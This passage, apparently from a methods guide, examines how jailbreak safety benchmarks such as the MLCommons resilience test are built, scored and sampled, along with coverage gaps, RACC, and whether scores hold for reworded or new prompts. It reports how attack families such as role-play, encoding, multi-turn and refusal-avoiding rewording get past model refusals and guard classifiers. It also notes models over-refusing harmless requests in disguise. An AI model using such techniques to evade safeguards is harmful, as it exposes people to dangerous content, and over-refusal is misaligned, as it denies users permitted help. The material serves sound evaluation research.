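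These are also the prompts most likely to have qualified through judge errors. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, independently each time. A prompt that draws twelve safe responses has about a 12% chance of qualifying by mistake. In most of those cases it gets exactly two false flags and ranks first. Reviewers can later remove harmless requests, but they can't tell from a harmful prompt's wording that models reliably refuse it.

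The final results are consistent with this. During screening, every seed request drew at least two unsafe verdicts out of twelve, or 16.7%. In the final test on eight models, the plain requests drew unsafe responses 11.08% of the time. For violent crimes, the rate was 1.56%, or 3 responses out of 192, whereas the screening rate implies at least 32. The eight models may be safer than the twelve used in screening. But some drop is expected when builders select prompts based on a few unsafe verdicts that were partly due to chance.

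Finally, two reviewers chose 24 of the 75 candidates for each hazard. They preferred short, direct and grammatical requests with a clearly harmful aim, because these keep their meaning when disguised in many different ways. The set therefore contains few long, rambling or indirect requests, and the attacks may work better on it than on the whole pool. Taking 24 from each hazard also gives every hazard equal weight in the overall average, however common or severe it is.

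### Choosing and configuring the attacks

The benchmark's taxonomy of attacks comes from *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and selected them by mechanism. They warn that well-publicised styles of attack otherwise dominate a test set. A model that has learned to resist those styles would then look more robust than it is. The benchmark has twelve attacks, with at least one in each of the taxonomy's eight categories. The researchers left one attack out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly, so its category has no score.

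Most attacks have settings that affect how well they work. The researchers tried various settings on about 15 development prompts, which they kept out of the final test, and used the settings that succeeded most often against three models. Tuning on the 264 seed requests instead would have fitted the attacks to the test. Fifteen prompts and three models give only 45 responses per setting if each model responds once, so the chosen setting may have done best by chance. This would make the attacks weaker than they could have been, but it wouldn't inflate their scores, because the final test uses other prompts.

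The benchmark was less successful at separating the models used to develop attacks from the models under test. Its rules exclude any model that helped to create or tune an attack, but after running the test, Maple and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B had done both. One attack used it to write prompts, and a compressed version of it was among the three models used to choose settings and also among the eight under test. They kept the model and the attack in the results, and plan to check for overlap in future by comparing the underlying models rather than the names that hosting companies give them.

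They also calculated how much the attack could have raised Qwen's score. Let R be the model's attack success rate over eleven attacks with equal numbers of responses. If the affected attack succeeded every time, removing it would leave

$$\frac{11R-1}{10} = R-\frac{1-R}{10}$$

At R = 40%, the rate would fall by at most 6 points. According to Maple and colleagues, removing the attack wouldn't change the model's grade. But the 6-point limit covers only the attack that used Qwen to write prompts. The choice of settings could also have made other attacks work better on Qwen.

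### The resilience gap

The benchmark's main measure is the resilience gap:

$$\text{resilience gap} = \text{safe rate on plain requests} - \text{safe rate on attack prompts}$$

A positive gap means the model was less safe under attack. Across the eight open-weight models, the unsafe response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

Three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. If all eight models count equally, the five larger ones must average about −0.5 points, so the smaller models account for the whole average increase. Among the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large models preliminary because they tested so few. The smaller models' average also includes Qwen, whose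 gap may be too high.

| Hazard | Gap in points | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, attack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
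| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The rate of responses judged unsafe varies much less across hazards with attack prompts than with plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most refusals to bypass where models refuse plain requests most often. But errors by the judge could produce a similar pattern. If the judge wrongly flags about the same share of safe responses to attack prompts in every hazard, none of the eleven rates can fall much below that share.

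The overall rate also depends on the mix of attacks. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time and structured-format attacks did so 32.8% of the time, while the rates for four other categories ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. Replacing one attack that works 12% of the time with one that works 35.7% of the time would raise the average over eleven attacks by about 2 percentage points.

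Version 0.5, which Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) described in *AILuminate Security*, had an average gap of 19.8 points on text, and none of the 39 text models had a negative gap. The two versions used different models, seed requests, attacks and judges, so the smaller gap in version 1.0 isn't evidence that models have become safer.

### How often the judge was wrong

The judge rates each response from 0 to 2 on whether it treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and separately on whether it gives practical help. For most hazards, a response that gets a 2 on either scale counts as unsafe. For privacy and sexual content, only the rating for practical help counts.

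Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 human-labelled responses, which came from 15 seed requests, ten attacks and twelve models. The judge passed 16.4% of the harmful responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. They had chosen a judge that misses little harm but raises more false alarms. The human labels are also uncertain. Nine people labelled 40 of the responses, with an agreement score of 0.88 on the final verdict, but one person labelled the rest.

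These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses would report an unsafe rate of about 37.9% even if every response were safe, but the reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The correction for judge error from the previous section, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also recommends, turns 18.65% into an impossible −42%. A likely reason is that the full benchmark contains a larger share of plain refusals, which are easy to judge, than the labelled sample.

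The true rate depends heavily on the missing figure. If the judge still catches 83.6% of harmful responses, a measured rate of 18.65% corresponds to these true rates:

| Safe responses wrongly flagged | Estimated true unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 11.8% |
| 15% | 5.3% |

To find that figure, people should label a random sample of the benchmark's own responses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the same advice for content moderation, because error rates from a convenience sample can make the correction wrong. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak. With the error rates found here, one point of error in the measured rate would become about 2.2 points after correction.

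Maple and colleagues divide each model's unsafe rate by that of a reference model, and they expect this to make their grades less sensitive to judge error than the raw rates. But the division doesn't cancel out the judge's false alarms. Suppose the reference model's true rate is 5% and another model's is 15%. The second model's ratio is 3, which gets the lowest grade, "Poor". If the judge catches 85% of harmful responses and flags 10% of safe ones for both models, the measured rates are 13.75% and 21.25%. The ratio falls to about 1.5, and the grade rises to "Fair".

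### Why three models did better under attack

Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps, but their results can't distinguish between them. A model may resist the attacks for the right reason, because it recognises the harmful request behind the disguise. It may instead recognise the disguise and refuse any request that uses it, which protects against known attacks but can also block harmless requests. Or it may fail to understand the disguised request and give a harmless reply.

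The judge may also miss harm when a response comes in an unusual format. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate rises from 10% to 14% under attack. The judge wrongly flags 10% of safe responses in both cases, but it catches 90% of harmful responses to plain prompts and only 50% of harmful responses to attack prompts. The measured rate then falls from 18% to 15.6%, so a true gap of 4 points becomes a measured gap of −2.4 points.

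*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) therefore recommends checking the judge separately in each condition. If each condition's rate could be off by five points, the difference between two conditions could be off by ten. The paper applies this to three measured differences, of 2.3, 7.0 and −16.7 points, and only the last is certain to keep its sign. By the same reasoning, the benchmark's overall gap of 7.57 points could be anywhere from about −2.4 to 17.6.

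A builder could separate some of these explanations by putting harmless requests into the same disguises. If a model answers them correctly, it can read the disguise, and the disguise alone doesn't make it refuse. A refusal suggests that the model is reacting to the form of the prompt, and an irrelevant reply suggests that it didn't understand. People would also need to read some of the responses that the judge marked as safe. Maple and colleagues say they may separately test refusals triggered by the disguise in future work.

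### Sampling error when attacks reuse seed requests

Each hazard has only 24 seed requests, and the attacks reuse them. Responses to the same seed request tend to agree, so they overlap in the way that near-duplicate prompts do. If every seed request meets the same number of attacks, the earlier formula for effective sample size simplifies to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where k is the number of seed requests, m is the number of attacks on each and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same seed request.

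If each of the 24 seed requests for one hazard is combined with all 11 attacks, testing one model produces 264 responses. If ρ is 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, and the responses carry as much information as 66 independent ones. At an unsafe rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points, compared with about 5 for 264 independent responses. The value of ρ is an assumption, and the actual assignment of attacks to seed requests is not public.

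Adding attacks would barely help. Even an unlimited number of attacks on 24 seed requests would be equivalent to at most 24 ÷ 0.3 = 80 independent responses. Doubling the seed requests to 48 and keeping 11 attacks would be equivalent to 132 and would shrink the margin to about 7 points.

The gap is also uncertain because the plain rate for one model and hazard comes from only 24 responses. If that rate is 10%, and a seed request's plain response has the same 0.3 correlation with its attack responses, the margin on the gap is about 11 points, so a 10-point gap could be due to chance. Over all 264 seed requests, the margin on a model's gap would be about 3.3 points, which is the size of GPT-OSS's gap.

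A builder with access to the individual verdicts doesn't need to guess the correlation. They can draw seed requests at random with replacement, keep all the responses for each one, recalculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples scientific papers in the same way. It also draws new values for the judge's error rates on each repeat, so the interval includes uncertainty about the judge.

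These margins apply only to the eleven attacks tested. A claim about attacks in general would need wider margins, because success rates vary a lot between attacks and eleven is a small sample.

### What the rates do not estimate

Maple and colleagues chose prompts that were harmful, clearly worded and easy to disguise, so the benchmark's rates don't estimate how often a model responds unsafely in ordinary use. That estimate would require a random sample of real conversations, most of which contain no harmful request.

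The rates also don't measure how likely a determined attacker is to succeed. Goel and colleagues state that their grades are not a risk assessment, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each of eleven attacks had an independent 18.65% chance of working on a request, at least one would work about 90% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since attacks tend to succeed on the same requests, but it could still be several times the average rate.

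Attackers can also spread an attack over several turns of conversation, which the benchmark doesn't test. Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) found in *Death by a Thousand Prompts* that multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn attacks. Maple and colleagues expect systems with added guardrails to be more resilient than a model alone, so commercial products may be less vulnerable than the benchmark results suggest.

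## Finding what the smaller set leaves out

A distilled set can miss a harm or a type of attack because the pool never contained it, or because the selection dropped it. A builder can restore what the selection dropped by going back to the pool, but anything the pool lacked needs new prompts or a plain statement that the set doesn't test it. The overall attack success rate doesn't reveal either kind of gap.

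### Building a coverage table

To find both kinds of gap, the builder can list everything the set ought to test and count the prompts for each item. The list should include harms, attack mechanisms, languages, conversation lengths and settings, such as ordinary chat or an assistant that uses tools. It should come from outside the pool, for example from a published taxonomy or the product's risk assessment, because a list made from the pool's labels would leave out anything the pool doesn't cover.

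Each cell needs two counts, one for the pool and one for the distilled set. In this invented example, a builder has chosen 100 English, single-turn prompts from a pool of 1,088:

| Harm | Plain request | Role-play | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 → 30 | 250 → 40 | 60 → 5 |
| Privacy | 200 → 12 | 90 → 10 | 8 → 0 |
| Weapons | 50 → 0 | 30 → 3 | 0 → 0 |

The gap for encoded weapons requests is inherited from the full set. The other two gaps come from selection, probably for different reasons. A random draw of 100 prompts would miss all eight encoded privacy requests about 46% of the time, so that gap could be due to chance. It would miss all 50 plain weapons requests less than 1% of the time, so the selection rule is evidently excluding them, perhaps because every development model refused them.

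The full table is too large to fill. Eleven harms, 17 mechanisms, three languages, two conversation lengths and two settings make 2,244 cells, and a set of 500 prompts would leave at least 1,744 of them empty. It is more realistic to cover every item on each list, and then the pairs that matter most. Covering every pairing of harm and mechanism would take at least 187 prompts.

The counts also depend on how the builder labels attacks that combine several mechanisms. In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues assign each attack to its dominant mechanism, so a prompt that combines role-play with encoding fills only one cell. If it counted in both, the table would look fuller, but a successful attack wouldn't show which mechanism had worked. It is best to record every mechanism but count only the dominant one towards coverage.

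### What selection drops

The six-prompt AIR-Bench subsets that ranked models well leave at least 308 of the benchmark's 314 risk categories untested. None of the methods that Spagliardi and colleagues compared has quotas for harm categories. In JBDistill, ranking prompts by success left out 45 of the 200 seed requests, while choosing them at random left out 10.

Random choice is no guarantee of coverage either. If a category makes up a share s of a large pool, the chance that n random prompts miss it altogether is

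$$P(\text{missed}) = (1-s)^n$$

| Category's share of the pool | 50 prompts | 100 prompts | 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

When a benchmark has many small categories, a smaller set is certain to miss some of them. If AIR-Bench's 314 categories were all the same size, 100 random prompts would miss about 228 of them on average, and 500 would miss about 59.

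A selection rule can also systematically remove certain kinds of prompts. Spagliardi and colleagues discard any prompt whose verdicts have a variance of 0.01 or less across the development models. With 70 models, a single dissenting verdict gives a variance of 0.014, so the rule removes only prompts on which every model agreed. This makes sense for ranking, but the discarded prompts include requests that every model refuses, probably including some of the most dangerous ones.

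Even a cell with prompts in it may tell a tester very little. If n independent prompts draw no harmful responses, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

which is close to 3/n once n is above about 20. With 24 prompts, the number of seed requests per hazard in the MLCommons benchmark, the limit is about 12%. With one prompt it is 95%, so a six-prompt subset hardly tests even the six categories it reaches.

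The limit of 12% is also optimistic, because it holds only if the requests are a random sample and the judge detects every failure. Maple and colleagues note that their seed requests aren't a random sample of each hazard, and their judge missed 16.4% of harmful responses in the labelled sample. At that miss rate, the limit would rise to about 14%.

Reusing the same 24 requests under eleven attacks gives 264 responses. If none is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful responses could be as low as 1.1% when the responses are independent, or as high as 12% when each request gets the same result under every attack.

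### Gaps that come with the sources

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, published in January 2026, is a review of 210 benchmarks that gives a sense of what a typical pool lacks. It sorts the benchmarks by how well people already understand the risks they test:

- 170 (81%) test known risks with predefined prompts or triggers.
- 33 search for new forms of known risks.
- Five test problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.
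- Two look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

Merging more benchmarks into a pool will therefore mostly add tests of known risks.

According to the review, only 72 of the 210 benchmarks specify "the risks they uncover". The phrase is ambiguous, but it seems to mean risks left uncovered, because it appears in a passage on blind spots and the examples are limitations. On that reading, the other 138 benchmarks (66%) don't specify what they leave out, so they give a builder little help in finding what is missing.

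The review also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) mainly or only measure the share of responses that fall into one of two classes, such as harmful or harmless. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. A builder who wants to keep the prompts that test for the most serious harms will usually have to add severity labels before selecting.

Another way to look for inherited gaps is to ignore the labels and group prompts by meaning. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, did this for five benchmarks: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and one from the company Gretel. They calculated that they needed 1,635 prompts from each, or 8,175 in total. They converted the prompts into embeddings, reduced these to two dimensions so that similar prompts lay close together,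 and applied k-means, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups. They chose six after comparing several options. GPT-4 then labeled each group from a few example prompts, using harms such as hate, self-harm, illegal weapons, privacy and criminal planning.

The benchmarks were spread unevenly over the groups. Gretel's prompts concentrated on privacy and WildGuardMix's on self-harm, so a pool drawn mainly from one of them would overrepresent that topic. The silhouette score of 0.470, on a scale from −1 to 1, indicates moderately distinct groups. It compares each prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. However, the researchers chose their settings partly to raise this score, and the reduction to two dimensions can distort distances.

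Prompt length may explain some of the pattern. The median prompt in Aegis, BeaverTails and AILuminate had between 55 and 136 characters, while the medians for Gretel and WildGuardMix were over 700. Those two benchmarks also have the most noticeable concentrations, so the groups could partly reflect style. Either way, a builder who prefers short, direct requests, as the MLCommons reviewers did, will lose most of the long prompts that describe a detailed situation. The coverage table should therefore include a column for prompt length.

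Clustering also can't reveal a harm that all five benchmarks lack, because it only groups prompts they already contain. Bennion and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks share an implicitly Western view of harm. Finding this kind of gap requires a list of harms from outside the benchmarks.

Testing tool use requires a separate list of attacks. An assistant that reads emails or web pages is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the instructions of the user or the application. The attacker may have a goal that no harm taxonomy includes, such as making a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, combined 20 public datasets into 444,498 distinct injection texts and had a language model sort 8,663 records into six classes by mechanism. As a check, one of the researchers separately labelled 300 records, and those class labels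 agreed closely with the model's.

Researchers found that most attacks combine several techniques from only a few of the six classes, and that widely used benchmarks for tool-using agents leave parts of the range of techniques untested. In a public competition where participants could adapt their attacks, they favoured the classes that those benchmarks undersample. A gap in a benchmark's coverage may therefore be where attackers go next. But this evidence comes from one competition, in which about 98% of distinct submissions failed, so it shows what attackers tried more than what worked.

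### Measuring coverage inside the model

A coverage table records what people think a prompt tests. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how the model represents the prompt internally. It adapts an idea from software testing, where coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests run.

The method starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts. Software records the values in the model's middle layers as the model reads these prompts, then finds the 64 directions along which the values vary most. Some directions match recognisable subjects, such as deception, violence or self-harm. The software then measures how strongly each prompt in a test set activates each direction.

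Three of the six criteria measure directions individually: the share that at least one prompt activates above a threshold, the share that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt, and how much of each direction's range from weak to strong the prompts reach. The other three measure combinations. One is the share of all pairs of directions that some prompt activates together. The other two divide the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and measure the share of clusters that the test set reaches and the share in which it has a prompt far from the centre.

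Suppose there are four directions, and the test set has one prompt that activates directions 1 and 2 and another that activates direction 3. Single-direction coverage is 75%, because the prompts activate three of the four directions. Pair coverage is only 17%, because directions 1 and 2 are the only one of the six possible pairs that a single prompt activates together.

Wei and colleagues validated the criteria by adding different kinds of prompts to a test set and checking whether coverage changed as expected. Coverage should rise with new harmful prompts, rise most with successful attacks, and barely rise with paraphrases or harmless prompts. The table shows the average change over three models, alongside results for older criteria that count individual neurons. The harmful prompts came from SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench.

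| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Paraphrases | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Successful attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

RACC clearly does better than counting neurons, which scores harmless prompts highest. But RACC's coverage still rises with repetition. On OR-Bench, paraphrases raised it more than half as much as new prompts did.

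With the test set fixed at 100 prompts, going from two harm categories to five also raised RACC's combined coverage score by 21%, and going to ten raised it by 52%. Scores on the neuron criteria barely changed.

The results for successful attacks are less consistent. Wei and colleagues tested different settings on one model, Vicuna 7B, and reported that successful attacks still raised coverage more than new harmful prompts did. But their SORRY-Bench figures show the reverse on five of the six criteria at the default settings. Individual prompts can also give odd results. In one test set, a harmless question about protecting user data from hackers added the most to pair coverage.

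To test whether higher coverage finds more successful attacks, the researchers made a pool in which 70% of the attack prompts had failed. They grouped the prompts into batches and started with the batches that added the most coverage. By the halfway point, RACC had found an average of 110 to 115 successful attacks, depending on the criteria used, compared with 89 for the neuron criteria. It had also covered 37 or 38 of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, compared with 33.

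This is some evidence that coverage helps to find failures, but the advantage varied. On Llama 2 7B, the criteria for combinations found 74 successful attacks, compared with 72 for the neuron criteria. The neuron criteria are also a weak comparison, since they reward harmless variation. The experiment doesn't test whether RACC beats drawing evenly from each category, which would take a builder less work.

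### Choosing between the measures

RACC measures prompts against its calibration set, so prompts about a harm missing from that set may add little coverage, even if that harm is the pool's most important gap. When Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two harm categories and tested it on prompts from two others, the combined score was 25% lower than for prompts from the original two. They treat this drop as a strength because it shows that the measure responds to the chosen subjects.

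The method also requires access to a model's internal values, which companies with closed models don't provide. The tests used open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Since each model has its own directions, the same prompt set can have a different coverage score on every model.

Counting categories works for any model and gives one answer for the set, but it depends on the labels and treats all prompts in a category as equivalent. A fraud category with 30 prompts about fake reviews gets the same count as one with 30 prompts that each cover a different kind of fraud.

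Embedding distance can find such gaps. For every prompt in the pool, software finds the most similar prompt in the distilled set, and a person reads the 50 pool prompts with the lowest similarity. If several of them concern the same unrepresented subject, the list of harms needs another row. This works better for harms than for attack mechanisms because ordinary embeddings group text by topic. Damianakis and Psounis made embeddings match mechanisms better by instructing the embedding model to represent how an attack is built rather than what it asks for, but agreement with their classes was still only about halfway between chance and a perfect match.

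Developers should therefore start with the coverage table, then use embedding distance to check the harms it lists. RACC is worth adding when a developer has the model's weights and wants to choose among prompts that look equally useful.

### Wording a partial claim

A coverage percentage depends on which list of attack types it is measured against. The MLCommons taxonomy divides single-turn attacks into eight categories and 17 more specific mechanisms. A set with one attack from each category covers 100% of the categories but only 47% of the mechanisms. The same set would cover less than 2% of the 507 types in the taxonomy by Iyer and colleagues. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) groups attacks into seven families, including persuasion and attacks that give the model conflicting goals.

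Maple and colleagues are careful about this. They claim to cover at least one mechanism in each category, not all 17. With one attack left unscored, the results come from eleven attacks in seven categories. As each attack counts towards one mechanism, they represent between seven and eleven of the 17, and at least six mechanisms have no score. A full statement of coverage might read:

The results cover 11 single-turn text attacks on eight open-weight models. The attacks come from seven of the eight categories in the MLCommons taxonomy and represent at most 11 of its 17 mechanisms. The eighth category has no score because the judge could not assess its attack reliably. The benchmark does not test multi-turn conversations, images, tool use or attempts to extract a system prompt.

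The statement should also list the languages and the number of prompts for each harm. Maple and colleagues keep the attacks and their pairing with seed requests secret, so outsiders can't fill in the harm-by-mechanism table. A builder with similar concerns could still publish the number of prompts in each cell, or at least the number of empty cells, without revealing any prompts.

Replacing prompts can make a claim inaccurate without anyone noticing. When an attack fails to transform a request properly, Maple and colleagues replace the prompt with one made by a different attack in the same category. The category count stays the same, but the number of prompts for each mechanism may change. The builder should recount the prompts for each mechanism after making all replacements and removing any prompts that the judge can't score.

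### Repairing the gaps

The most direct repair is to set quotas before selection and apply the selection rule separately within each one. The MLCommons set does this for harms. Zhang and colleagues write the general problem as

$$\max_{S}\ \text{effectiveness}(S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S| = n,\ \ \text{coverage}(S) \ge \alpha$$

where S is the distilled set, n its size and α the lowest acceptable coverage of seed requests. The same form works with a minimum for every harm, mechanism or language.

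Sets built for ranking can have quotas too. The difficulty-balanced method, for example, could draw from each harm category in turn, as it does from each difficulty group. The effect on ranking is hard to predict, because difficulty quotas made the ranking slightly worse on AIR-Bench but better on SafetyBench. A builder should therefore compare the rankings with and without quotas.

Quotas based on how often people make each kind of request can leave too few prompts for rare harms. The review of 210 benchmarks reports these rates in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations: 0.05% for self-harm, 0.14% for hate, 0.79% for violence and 5.93% for sexual content. If 500 prompts followed these proportions, about 429 would concern sexual content and only four self-harm. Equal quotas would give each category 125. The builder can then weight the results by real-world frequency to estimate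 how often failures would occur in ordinary use.

The builder can choose the minimum number of prompts per cell using the upper limit on the failure rate when no failures are observed. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, a tester needs 29 independent prompts without a failure. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299. Requiring 29 prompts for each of the 187 combinations of harm and mechanism would take 5,423 prompts, nearly as many as AIR-Bench contains. But each prompt counts towards both a harm and a mechanism, so 493 prompts are enough to give each of the 17 mechanisms and 11 harms at least 29. Each combination would then have fewer than three prompts on average, so the builder should raise the minimum for the few that matter most.

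If the pool has too few prompts for a cell, paraphrasing the existing ones won't fill the gap, because near-duplicates provide little independent evidence. The builder has to write new requests or report the gap. Speakers of each language should check the prompts in that language, because a translation can soften a request or miss harms specific to a region.

Prompts that test for rare but severe harms should go on a separate list that the selection rule can't change. In a set of 500 prompts, one failure moves the attack success rate by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error, even if the response gives instructions for a weapon. Testers should therefore report failures on this list individually and have a person read each one. Prompts should stay on the list even if every current model refuses them.

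A builder can choose the harms for this list using the questions Maple and colleagues asked when deciding which results were safe to publish. They considered how severe and widespread the worst realistic harm would be, whether it could be reversed, whether the content had any lawful purpose, whether information was the main thing an attacker lacked, and how sophisticated the likely attackers were. They scrutinised indiscriminate weapons closely because the worst outcomes are catastrophic and depend on specialised knowledge. Even if testers see no failures on a list of 60 such requests, the true failure rate could still be about 5%, so they should report the number of requests and attempts alongside the result.

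## Checking whether scores on known prompts hold for new ones

A low attack success rate on published prompts is reassuring only if the model does about as well on prompts its developer has never seen. Four tests check this, each more demanding than the one before. The table applies them to the request for fake café reviews.

| Test | Example | What passing shows |
|---|---|---|
| New wording of a known request | Asking for "twenty glowing comments about my café from made-up customers" | The model doesn't depend on the exact text of the prompt |
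| New request | Asking for a reference from a landlord who doesn't exist | Its refusals extend to similar harms that aren't in the set |
| Unseen attack family | Disguising the review request by a mechanism the developer never trained against | Its defences don't depend on having seen that mechanism |
| Attacker who adapts | Reading each refusal and revising the prompt | This attacker failed within a stated number of tries |

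Passing means doing about as well as on known prompts of similar difficulty. Each test also needs harmless requests, to detect over-refusal.

### New wording

Golchin and Wetter reworded known requests to remove overt warning words, such as "steal", while trying to keep the harmful aim. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate over ten models was 3.86% before the rewording and 87.54% after it. On HarmBench, the rate was 10.55% before and 79.10% after. They had developed the method on these two benchmarks, but it worked equally well on a third, StrongREJECT, where the rate rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

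One objection is that a reworded request may ask for something less harmful than the original. Golchin and Wetter tried to control for this by having the judge compare each response with the original aim. They counted a success only if the response was both unsafe and practical in the real world. However, the judge rated 98–99% of the unsafe responses as practical, so the practicality requirement excluded almost none of them. This may be because nearly all of them were practical, or because the check was too lenient.

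GPT-5.1 also judged the responses to the requests it had reworded. On 100 responses, its safety verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts 90% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the responses fell into one class, and a judge that called everything unsafe could also have scored well. Still, if all the disagreements were false alarms, the AdvBench figure would fall by only about 10 points, to roughly 78%, so judge errors on that scale can't explain the increase.

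Both authors work for Labelbox, a data company that may benefit if customers stop trusting free public datasets. They published their instructions and settings, so other researchers can repeat the experiment.

A more serious limitation is that the rewording changed the context of the requests as well as the warning words, which makes it closer to an attack than to a neutral paraphrase. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase came from changing the words alone.

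In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried more ordinary changes. They sent five models 370 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, each in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. On average, 12.4% of responses to the originals were unsafe, compared with 7.9% to 12.5% for the other forms.

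The average is stable, but responses to individual requests change. Depending on the model, 5–13% of requests drew a safe response in their original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form. This doesn't seem to be due to chance, because sending the original five times to two of the models produced no new failures. Rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Of 250 such requests, 6–18% were answered in their original form but refused in another.

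Scores on known prompts therefore seem to hold under ordinary paraphrasing, but not under rewording designed to avoid refusals. A builder can trust the average score more than the result for any single request. When individual results matter, as with a list of severe harms, testing several wordings is worthwhile. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, testing one wording found about 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five forms, and testing three found about 85%.

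### New requests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, classifiers that screen requests before they reach the main model. It used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. A guard was right if it blocked a harmful prompt or let a harmless one through.

Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but classified only 33.8% of the new prompts correctly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that guards may have overfitted to public benchmarks or been trained on them.

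Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. By Young's totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore score much higher on the public prompts, even if it has never seen either set. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, let through 97% of the harmless prompts but blocked only 22% of the harmful ones.

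A fairer comparison uses only the harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard got 49 of the new prompts right. If those included all ten harmless prompts, it blocked 39 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29%. If they included none, it blocked 49, or 36%. The same calculation gives a range for each guard:

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Reported drop | Drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 points | 53 to 62 points |
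| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |

The drop nearly disappears for LlamaGuard-3-8B but remains very large for Qwen3Guard. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's consistency is weak evidence that it works well, because a guard that blocked prompts at random would also show no drop. It blocked about half the harmful prompts in both sets and about a third of the harmless ones.

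Even Qwen3Guard's drop can't be attributed to memorisation alone, because the new prompts were different in kind and perhaps harder. The public benchmark prompts tend to state a harmful aim openly, whereas many of the new ones present it as research or company business. Some may not be harmful at all, such as a question in the borderline category about which household chemicals people should never mix. Guards let through 88% of the prompts in this category, and Young counted these as failures.

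Results also varied widely among the public prompts. Across all the guards, error rates were 9–28% on the JailbreakBench categories but 55–57% on two collections of known jailbreaks. If exposure were the main influence on the scores, guards should have done better on jailbreaks that had circulated for years. Young acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination, and that choosing attack styles expected to succeed may have biased the new prompts.

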